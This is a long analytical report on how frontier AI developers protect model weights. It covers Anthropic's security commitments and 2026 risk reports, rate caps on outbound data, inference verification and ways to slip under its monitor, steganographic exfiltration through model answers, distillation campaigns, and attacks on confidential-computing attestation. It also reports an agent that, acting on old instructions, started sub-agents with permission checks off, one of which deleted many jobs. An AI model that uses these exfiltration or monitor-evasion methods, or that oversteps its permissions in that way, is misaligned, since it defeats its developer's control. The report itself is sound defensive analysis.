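Anthropic's customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop AI models themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic's ASL-3 security commitment covers corporate espionage teams, and Habryka reads this as including a team at a hosting company, which would start with access to the machines. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand such a team and concluded that it was probably breaking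 its commitment.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post, and another Anthropic employee replied in more detail. This employee had the impression that the company was highly protected against every group in scope, including partners' staff who have physical access to machines but no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that the judgement was not theirs to make, and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka objected that anyone at a partner company who does have authorised access would still count as a sophisticated insider, so the claim would not cover them. Habryka thought there might be hundreds of such people with opportunity and motive, or perhaps only tens.

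Much of this dispute is about what "access" means. If it means being able to touch the machine, a cloud company technician who replaces faulty servers has standing access to a system that processes weights, and so is out of scope. If it means having a login, the technician is a basic insider, and Anthropic owes the public some evidence that this person would fail to steal the weights. The employee's reply uses the second definition, which demands more of Anthropic.

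The 2025 document lacks that evidence. Anthropic writes there that partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protection against insider threats and penetration tests, but does not show that the partners met this requirement. A control that the host operates is also weak evidence of protection against the host itself, unless the hardware hides the weights from whoever runs the machine. Habryka's objection shows that the published argument fails to address the physical route, where the hypothetical developer's unencrypted host drives also went unnoticed. It does not show that a cloud company could steal Claude without getting caught.

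### Ten controls in two reports

Anthropic kept the goal of ASL-3 in version 3 of its policy, which governs the February 2026 Risk Report, but dropped the list of required controls, which it called "overly rigid". This moves the policy closer to what Buhl and colleagues ask for, a claim about an outcome instead of a checklist. But the old criteria also required the company to describe its audits and its arrangements with partners, and the new appendix on weight security, about two pages long, mentions neither. The appendix is also worded more tentatively. The safeguards "aim to be" protective, and the security programme "attempts to implement" defence in layers.

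The appendix to the Sabotage Risk Report has nearly the same text. Both list ten "notable" controls, each with a sentence or so about its purpose. The last column of this table gives an example of what a reviewer would still have to find out.

| Control | Purpose | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make a large theft slow and visible | How much can leave in a day |
| Second employee's approval | Stop one stolen account from being enough | Who can override it |
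| Approved software only, on staff devices | Block malware | Whether servers have the same rule |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Which accounts are exempt |
| Approved company devices only | Shut out an attacker's own machine | Whether partners' staff are bound by it |
| Limits on cloud storage locations | Keep weights inside the perimeter | Whether it covers compressed copies |
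| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Shorten the use of stolen credentials | How much a thief can copy in an hour |
| Separate network zones | Stop an intruder from spreading | Which systems can cross between zones |
| Central monitoring | Reveal suspicious patterns quickly | How fast anyone responds |
| Rejection of requests from unapproved networks | Make stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Whether an intruder can work from inside |

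These questions matter because the controls depend on each other. In the hypothetical developer's cluster, a steady gigabit per second moves 450 gigabytes in an hour, and a thief needs only 250 for a compressed copy. Hourly re-authentication would not stop that thief unless outgoing data was also tightly limited. Readers can't tell from the list how strong the two controls are together.

Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic gives test results for an AI model that checks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, inside the company. In an early pilot test, this monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 in a set from the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 from another group of researchers, and all five of a set of edited real examples. The tests are small and partly artificial, but the results are specific enough for a reader to challenge. The appendix on weight security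 contains no figures like these.

Anthropic also changed its reason for leaving out states and sophisticated insiders. In 2025, the reason was that states would gain little from the model. In both 2026 appendices, Anthropic writes that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The 2025 reason was part of an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. The 2026 admission doesn't support that conclusion, so the case now needs another reason to think that theft by a state would do little harm.

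As a whole, the Sabotage Risk Report is much closer to a full assurance case. It makes four claims about whether Claude Opus 4.6 has dangerous goals, could hide them or could carry out a complex plan unseen. It then works through eight pathways to harm, including one in which the model copies itself out of the company. It states limitations and explains which claims depend on which. Weight security is covered in a list near the end, in section 8.5. In the text on monitoring, Anthropic refers readers to "Appendix 10" for these details, but the report has no such appendix. An assurance case with explicit links between claims and evidence would have exposed this small error.

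### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August, Anthropic again limited the threats ASL-3 covers to criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. It gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. New computing capacity is coming from providers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers faster than defenders are maturing. And as developers close the legitimate or easy ways to access a model's capabilities, theft becomes relatively more attractive. These reasons work as published defeaters because each gives a specific way that a claim that holds today might fail next year.

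The ten controls reappeared, with caveats attached to six of them. Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify which six controls they qualified. In February it had already redacted some text about two-party approval, so that is probably one of the six. If so, five of the other nine have a hidden caveat. Suppose that a reader relies on two of those nine, and that every combination is equally likely. The chance that neither has a caveat is

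4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6

Redaction is reasonable here because a list of weak points would help a thief, but outsiders who can't read the caveats need to hear from someone independent who has. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) behind the August report sets rules for who external reviewers are and what they can see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could request such a review but had not. Anthropic did ask an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal records. The model's review, produced in 24 minutes, described the section it examined as largely faithful and criticised the complete redaction of one incident. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but a review by its own model is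 not independent.

The August report also disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions the company trains and does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it but does not prevent theft. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company's openness but objected that ASL-3 was no longer enough, since the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry also call for stronger security. As Mowshowitz summarises them, weight theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have a high level of access, a standard Anthropic does not claim to meet.

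### What 2026 added to the evidence

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to misuse of its models. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply human ratings for training, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and shut off the access the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

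So the incident is consistent with the claim about weight theft, but it shows how narrow that claim is. Anthropic protects weights because a thief could use the model without safeguards, and the contractors got a model without some of its safeguards by stealing a key. The company could cancel the key, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the weights. A complete assurance case about dangerous access to the model would need one branch for theft of the weights and another for theft of credentials, and both would need to cover vendors.

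Anthropic also discovered that its biological filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had produced about 133 million exchanges on those platforms. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. It admits that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report had left a whole part of the system out of the case, much as the hypothetical developer left the host drives off the asset register. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist than it had thought. The same reasoning applies to its list of attack vectors, which Anthropic also drew up and which also has to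 be complete.

A third failure more directly concerns the "central monitoring" in the list of controls. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the damage, not monitoring, led to the discovery. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. New controls would very likely block a repeat, but the company's offline monitoring still does not cover everyone who uses AI agents on such clusters.

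Meanwhile, Anthropic was rebuilding much of its security. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including some research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers rotated into security and safeguards. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

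The results included fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, internal services that verify each other's identity, and computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic had cited limits on outgoing data as a notable control since May 2025, but in spring 2026 it still had to make blocking the default. The earlier documents were accurate, since they described limits on the rate of traffic and in 2025 called them preliminary. But a reader who saw the control listed in February could not have known how much of this work remained.

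The cut in standing access also makes the published claim more meaningful. Everyone with such access is a sophisticated insider, so the ASL-3 claim does not cover theft by them. If 400 people can reach the systems that process the weights, the claim excludes 400 possible thieves, and a cut to 40 people would reduce that number to 40. These numbers are invented, because Anthropic has not published its own. The real figures from before and after the cut would be better evidence than more description of the controls, and publishing them would probably be of little help to an attacker.

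At the end of August, after its models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that improving its defences was even more urgent than it had believed. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Together, the delay and the spring effort are good evidence that Anthropic will give up time and revenue for security. The delay is weaker evidence about how secure the weights are, because a company might delay a model if its standards are high or if it has found serious problems.

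### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework. Version 2, from April 2025, has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs security controls that meet a standard in the framework's appendix, which covers topics such as threat modelling, layered defence, access management and audits. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that threshold until it had written one.

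*Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights section 4.4 of the framework, in which OpenAI accepts that a model in internal use may need more security than its public models. This appears to be an exception among such policies. The article recommends that every developer protect internal models against at least OC4, RAND's category for the standard operations of leading states. By its own account, Anthropic could not provide that level of protection for Model 2.

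OpenAI describes its actual security measures in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI treated as High for biology. Its system card has a short passage on weight theft, with a shorter list of controls than Anthropic's: access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and teams that work on intrusions, threat intelligence and insiders. The passage doesn't specify which class of attacker these controls should stop. Without that, nobody could disprove a claim that the controls are sufficient, and it is hard to say what evidence would support it.

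The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs dangerous capabilities with RAND's security levels. A model that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks should have about SL2 protection. One that substantially accelerates AI research should have SL3, and one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams should have SL4. These levels make the attackers much clearer than they are in OpenAI's documents. The framework also explains how the level of protection depends on what a thief would gain, which Anthropic's recent appendices no longer do. But it supplies only the top-level goals of an assurance case. As the previous section noted, it adopts RAND's goals without the concrete measures, and it does not try to prove that Google's systems meet any of the levels.

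None of the three companies has published a full security case for its model weights. Anthropic came closest in May 2025, when it stated a claim, named the attackers, listed the routes of attack and gave reasons why particular controls would obstruct them. It mainly lacked test results and evidence about partners. Its two 2026 appendices, and the August one as far as ai.rud.is describes it, are lists of controls with a clear statement of scope. They are still more useful than OpenAI's passage because readers can tell which attackers Anthropic does not expect to stop.

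The companies may have better cases in private, and they can fairly say that a public document is the wrong place for a complete one. But the failures of 2026 suggest that Anthropic's internal understanding also had gaps. If Anthropic had a private case in February that covered its human feedback platforms, nobody used it when writing the Risk Report.

### The assessments reported in December 2026

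In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's SL3. This comparison is useful because the companies' own documents do not rate them on a common scale. The ratings are also consistent with what Anthropic says about states, since a company near SL3 has no basis for claiming that it would stop OC4 or OC5 attackers.

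The finding is harder to interpret for the attackers whom Anthropic does claim to stop. Organised criminals and industrial spies belong to OC3, so a company slightly below SL3 might not stop them, which would be hard to reconcile with being "highly protected". But Anthropic might fall short only against employees who have access to the weights. RAND includes these employees in OC3, whereas Anthropic doesn't claim to stop them, so it could fall short of SL3 and still meet ASL-3.

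To decide between these readings, an outsider would need to know which version of SL3 the assessors used, which requirements each company missed, and whether the assessors tested the controls or only checked that they existed.

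## Limiting outbound data so that weights cannot leave

Anthropic and OpenAI both list limits on outgoing data among their controls. If the limit is low enough, a developer can argue that no attacker, however skilled, could send the weights out over the network, because the transfer would take too long. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), pointed out that this defence suits weights unusually well, because they are much larger than most data companies need to protect.

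### The argument for a cap

Thiergart and colleagues use this argument in their draft SL5 standard, in the guidance for SC-7(10), the control in NIST's catalogue on preventing exfiltration. They put every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building, and require hardware that caps the rate at which data flows out. The argument has four premises:

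1. All data leaving the enclave passes through the capped link.
2. The hardware enforces the cap whatever the software on either side does.
3. At the capped rate, a useful copy of the weights takes longer to send than the period of the claim.
4. The outputs that people need from the enclave fit under the cap.

If the first three premises are true, the weights cannot leave over the network in time, even if an intruder controls every computer in the enclave and nobody notices. The argument therefore applies equally to a criminal gang and a leading state, as long as they try to take the weights over the network. The fourth premise determines whether the developer can operate under the cap. The standard assumes that models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and a developer for whom this is false needs other controls.

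The third premise is simple arithmetic for the 1-terabyte model. The last column covers a copy that an attacker has rounded to four bits per weight.

| Outbound rate | Full model (1 terabyte) | Rounded copy (250 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

The slowest rate looks safe until one remembers that the developer's claim covers 12 months. In that time, 10 kilobytes per second adds up to 315 gigabytes, more than the thief needs. The worked claim allowed only 40 gigabytes through the network, which means a cap of

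40 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,270 bytes per second

or about the speed of a fax machine.

A training cluster might manage with a cap on outbound data. Engineers outside the enclave need scores, charts and alarms, and they can read the bulky logs on machines inside it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce outbound data, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. Anything too big for the cap, such as finished weights bound for another site, has to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question. The draft leaves each developer to work out a cap from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

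### Why serving customers is harder

With a cap of 1,270 bytes per second, the developer could serve about a dozen conversations at once. A service that emits a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at about 2 bytes each, needs a cap of at least 2 megabytes per second. At that rate, a terabyte can leave in just under 6 days, and the rounded copy can leave in a day and a half.

Customers would complain if they received raw weights instead of answers, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. At many points in an answer, several words would work equally well. A compromised server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice with a customer account can read the bits back. This is slower than sending the weights openly, because there is little choice of word at most points and the accomplice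 receives only some of the answers, so six days is the attacker's best case.

Real services may be worse off than the example. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte, so with only a cap on outbound data, the weights could leave in about a day. The standard's assumption about the relative sizes of weights and output does not hold for such a service.

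Greenblatt expected the problem to be smaller for a company's best model. A company that planned to generate far more tokens than it had trained on would usually do better to spend more on training, so the number of tokens generated should stay within a factor of ten or a hundred of the number trained on. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply force attackers to break physical security, and a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even without a guarantee. A later note on the post gives a less hopeful assessment, because companies had begun to favour smaller models.

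One remedy is to compress the answers so that the cap can be lowered. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model outside the boundary predict the text, so that the large model's server sent only what the small model could not predict. When the large model also rewrote its answers to be brief, they shrank to about 3% of their original size. The example service's million tokens per second, roughly 4 megabytes of plain text, would then shrink to 120 kilobytes, and sending a terabyte at that rate would take 96 days.

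The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, in which the small model sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer. On a set of school mathematics problems that only the stronger models had solved, the small model then got 23% right. But it got 19% right when it answered the questions itself, so most of the gain came from reworking its answer. A company could not run a general service this way yet.

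### Checking that the model wrote the answers

The developer can also make it harder to hide data in the model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice and check whether the server returned the expected token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) turns this check into a defence called inference verification.

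Their attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and can also pose as any number of customers. The defence works in three steps:

1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, with the seed.
2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. The security team investigates answers whose tokens differ too much from the expected ones.

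Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. The verifier can also check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

An honest server does not always return the expected token, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and this can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. An attacker who wants to pass the check can hide data only in choices that the verifier would accept. A position with *k* acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is 0 bits for one token, 1 bit for two and 3 bits for eight. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on the data an attacker can steal, whatever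 method they use to hide it.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. A 1-terabyte model with a terabyte of traffic a day would take over 200 days to steal instead of one. In the example, 0.5% of 2 megabytes per second is 10 kilobytes per second, the slowest rate in the table. Even at that rate, the rounded copy would get out within the year, and the network's 40-gigabyte share would get out in 46 days.

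The result also depends on assumptions that need their own claims in the assurance case. The attacker must not be able to reach the verifier, alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict which answers will be checked. The verifier therefore has to be more trustworthy than the server it checks. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on a nearly isolated machine or in a trusted execution environment. The second option would make the case depend on the hardware attestation argument as well.

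False alarms are another difficulty. The abstract gives a rate below 1% for honest tokens wrongly flagged, while the list of results gives 0.01%. If the verifier checked all of the example's traffic, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false flags per second, and a 0.01% rate would produce 100. Under the study's scheme, each company decides how many flags should count as an alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest alarm rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method rates "dangerous". The rule flagged nearly all the honest traffic and completely missed an attacker who did not know the seed. That attacker used only likely tokens, which the method rates no worse than "suspicious", while rounding noise in honest traffic occasionally produced an unlikely one.

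Their own monitor accumulates evidence over many answers. It first measures, on honest traffic, how often an answer contains a wrong token at a point where the choice was not close. It then raises a running score when this happens too often, lowers it otherwise, and triggers an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, provided that live traffic resembles the honest traffic used for the measurement. The monitor detected the attacker without the seed in every simulated run on four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

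An attacker who knows the seed can return the expected token everywhere except at near-ties, where honest servers also sometimes return a different token. This attacker is more realistic than one without the seed, because a server that picks the tokens normally has to know it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the monitor. At that rate, the example service would leak 3.8 kilobytes per second, or 40 gigabytes in four months. The service sends 250 answers in well under a second, so a real monitor would have much longer to collect evidence. But the extra time helps only if the attack causes more mismatches than the monitor is calibrated to treat as normal.

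### How small a useful copy can be

The third premise of the cap also depends on the size of a useful copy, and 250 gigabytes may be too generous. Companies compress models so that they still run fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that this allows compression by a factor of 16 to 100. They estimate the days needed for a theft as

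T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of those bits that can hide data. Their example has 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts and a 10% share. If users receive only text, compression by a factor of 32 cuts the time from 16 years to 188 days. If each user also receives one picture a day, it cuts the time from 118 days to under four. So adding the picture helps the attacker even more than the compression does, which is a good reason to generate images on machines that do not hold the main model's weights.

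These numbers are generous to an attacker, who would have to run 200,000 accounts every day without arousing suspicion. The evidence for extreme compression is also thin. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, compressed about 14-fold and then repaired, scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model, compressed about 11-fold, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test what the compressed model could still do.

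Even so, compression by a factor of 16 would shrink the developer's model to 62.5 gigabytes. Under the worked claim, up to 40 gigabytes could leave by each of five routes, so two routes would be enough to steal the compressed model. To prevent this, each route would need a limit of about 12 gigabytes, and the network cap would fall to 380 bytes per second. The developer can compress its own model as far as possible and test what still works, which would give better evidence than these small models do.

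Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this made a compressed copy only 3–10% larger. A hidden watermark recording where and when a copy was made added almost no overhead and survived light retraining. The watermark would help trace a theft, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it.

### Routes that avoid the cap

A cap on outbound data is useless if the data can leave by another route. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points to management networks and covert channels as well as the main network. Engineers use a management network to restart and repair machines when the main network is down, and a diagram of customer traffic can easily omit it. If the management network has a 1-gigabit link that bypasses the limiter, the rounded copy can leave in 33 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues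 add two ordinary mistakes: a training job that writes weights to storage anyone can read, and a developer's valid credentials that let someone copy a checkpoint to an outside cloud account.

A network diagram is poor evidence that no such route exists, for the same reason that the asset register was poor evidence about the host drives. SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests at intervals the developer chooses. A useful test would start inside the enclave, try to send data out through every physical port, and measure how much arrives outside. The developer would have to repeat it whenever the cabling changed.

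A cap on outbound data does not stop small secrets from leaving. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected site and then needs only the key from the main one. A typical key is 32 bytes. It would pass through the fax-speed cap in a fraction of a second, and even at 0.03 bits per token it would fit in about 8,500 tokens of ordinary answers. The cap therefore protects the weights only if no other site holds an encrypted copy that a key from this site could decrypt.

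Physical theft avoids the network. A person who takes ten minutes to walk out with a 1-terabyte drive moves 1.7 gigabytes per second. The SL5 draft requires every large transfer to go by drive, which puts more drives in transit, so the argument also has to cover how those drives are encrypted and who holds their keys. Greenblatt still considers forcing attackers into physical theft a big win. Physical theft requires somebody on site, whom guards and searches might catch. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

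A cap on outbound data does little to prevent an intruder from running the model on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than stealing the weights, since the developer can end it once somebody notices.

### Copying the model through its answers

A copier can distill a model without breaking in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns against Claude since February to seven more laboratories based in China and gives totals for five of them.

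| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies.

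Neither of the defences in this section would have stopped them. If each of Alibaba's exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, the campaign would total about 300 gigabytes. The example service emits that much in 42 hours, so the campaign would make up about 2% of normal traffic over three months. A cap low enough to block it would also block customers. Inference verification would pass every answer because the model did generate them.

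Whoever copies a model this way gets an imitation, not the weights. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original. But Anthropic reports large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and the imitation does not inherit Claude's safeguards. The developer's claim about theft does not cover imitations.

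A separate claim about distillation would need different evidence, such as how many exchanges one organisation can collect before the developer cuts it off. Anthropic links suspicious accounts to the organisations behind them, blocks requests that look like extraction, gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and can demand proof of identity. The campaigns got around some of these measures. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered hidden reasoning by saving the coded reference that Claude returns in its place and getting Claude to expand it in a new session. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use.

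## Confidential computing and the argument from hardware attestation

A cap on outbound data slows a thief who controls a serving host, but the weights remain readable in that host's memory. Anyone who administers the machine can reach them, including the staff of a cloud company that owns it. Confidential computing aims to remove this access by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which firmware and software it is running. With isolation and attestation, the developer can argue that only approved code handles readable weights.

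The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains how to build an AI service with confidential computing. In such a service, the model's owner, the user, and the service provider that supplies the machines each want to protect their secrets without trusting the other two. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so some machine has to decrypt both the weights and the request.

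### One request from start to finish

The first four steps take place when a host starts up, before it handles any requests.

1. The processor starts from a small program fixed in the chip. This program checks the chip maker's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece checks the one after it. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte. The measurements cover the boot process, the operating system and the serving program.
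3. The serving program, now inside the TEE, creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurements and the public key.
4. The program sends this document to a key management service, which holds the key to the encrypted weights. The service checks the signature and the measurements. If they belong to the approved program, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only this TEE can open it.
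5. The user's software checks an attestation document too, then encrypts the request so that only the TEE can read it. The host forwards data that it cannot read.
6. The program decrypts the request inside the TEE, and the model computes on unencrypted data. An accelerator chip does most of this work, so the protected area has to include it.
7. The program encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE, and the user's software decrypts it.

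This design would help the hypothetical developer with the forgotten host drives. The drives could cache only encrypted weights, because unencrypted weights would never leave the TEE. The hardware would also encrypt a running host's main memory.

### What users and developers can each claim

The claim for users, that only they and the approved program can read their requests and answers, depends on step 5. In a simpler design, the service provider decrypts the request on arrival and forwards it to the TEE. The weights are just as safe in that design, but the provider can read what users write. Users also need some way to review the program, or they have to trust the model's owner not to keep copies of their requests and answers.

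For the developer, the claim is that nobody can get readable weights out of the serving hosts. That claim does not cover the training cluster, the researchers' copies or the backups, any of which could give a thief the whole model. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even their owner cannot read them directly. They leave the design of such a training system to others.

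Protecting users' privacy makes other parts of the developer's case harder to make. Misuse filters have to read requests, and the inference verification described earlier depends on a gateway that logs every prompt and answer. If only the TEE can read the prompts and answers, those controls have to move inside it or have their own keys. Both options enlarge the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the claim to hold.

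Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, uses attestation to support a security claim to users. When Apple introduced the system in 2024, it said that a user's device would send requests only to servers whose attested software appeared in a public log, and that outside researchers could inspect that software. This gave users less reason to worry about an individual Apple administrator, but they still relied on Apple's keys and hardware, since Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers. A developer that rents machines from a cloud company has to rely on several companies while protecting its own secret from them.

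The location of the key service matters as much as the TEE. If the developer uses the cloud company's own key service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without compromising a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. A service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestation documents correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make this option necessary. It is difficult to build with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage.

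### The chain of assumptions

The argument from attestation is a chain, and the developer has to defend every link.

| Link | What the argument assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's keys | Only a genuine, protected chip can sign a valid attestation | Theft of a signing key from the maker or from a chip |
| Firmware | It measures software correctly and keeps the TEE isolated | An exploitable flaw, or a return to an old version that has one |
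| Reviewed software image | The approved program does not leak weights or requests | A bug, or code that somebody adds during the build |
| Cryptography | Nobody can forge a signature or decrypt without the key | A mathematical advance or a quantum computer |
| No physical tampering | Nobody attaches equipment to a running machine | A technician or intruder with access to the host |

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes these assumptions for the TEE in AMD's server processors. The design is meant to protect against a hostile hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on a host, but not against physical attacks on the chip by the company that houses the machine. In a cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the machine, so the user of a TEE still relies on the technicians of a company whose software they distrust. The design also does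 not protect availability, because whoever runs the host can switch it off.

The developer has the most control over the software image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, generic program that loads any model and contains no secrets, with source code open to everyone who relies on it. A reviewer who approves the source code still needs to confirm that the running program came from it. With a reproducible build, several parties can compile the same source separately and check that they get identical files. For small enough programs, engineers can also prove some security properties mathematically.

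Approval also has to be reversible. Suppose the developer finds a bug in version 12 of its serving program and releases version 13. If the key service still accepts version 12, an attacker can start the old program in a genuine TEE, obtain an accurate attestation, exploit the bug and read the weights. Evidence for this link therefore has to include the key service's current list of approved measurements and a test in which it rejects a retired one.

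### A software attack on the chip's own keys

AMD's chips have a built-in defence against attacks that exploit old firmware. Each chip contains a secret seed and derives its signing key by hashing the seed repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. Reversing a hash is infeasible, so someone who breaks old firmware can't use its key to compute the key for a newer version. But anyone who gets the seed can compute the key for every version.

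In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to recover that seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this TEE. They started with full control of the host, including the ability to install outdated firmware, and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. With the seed, they could forge a valid attestation for any firmware version.

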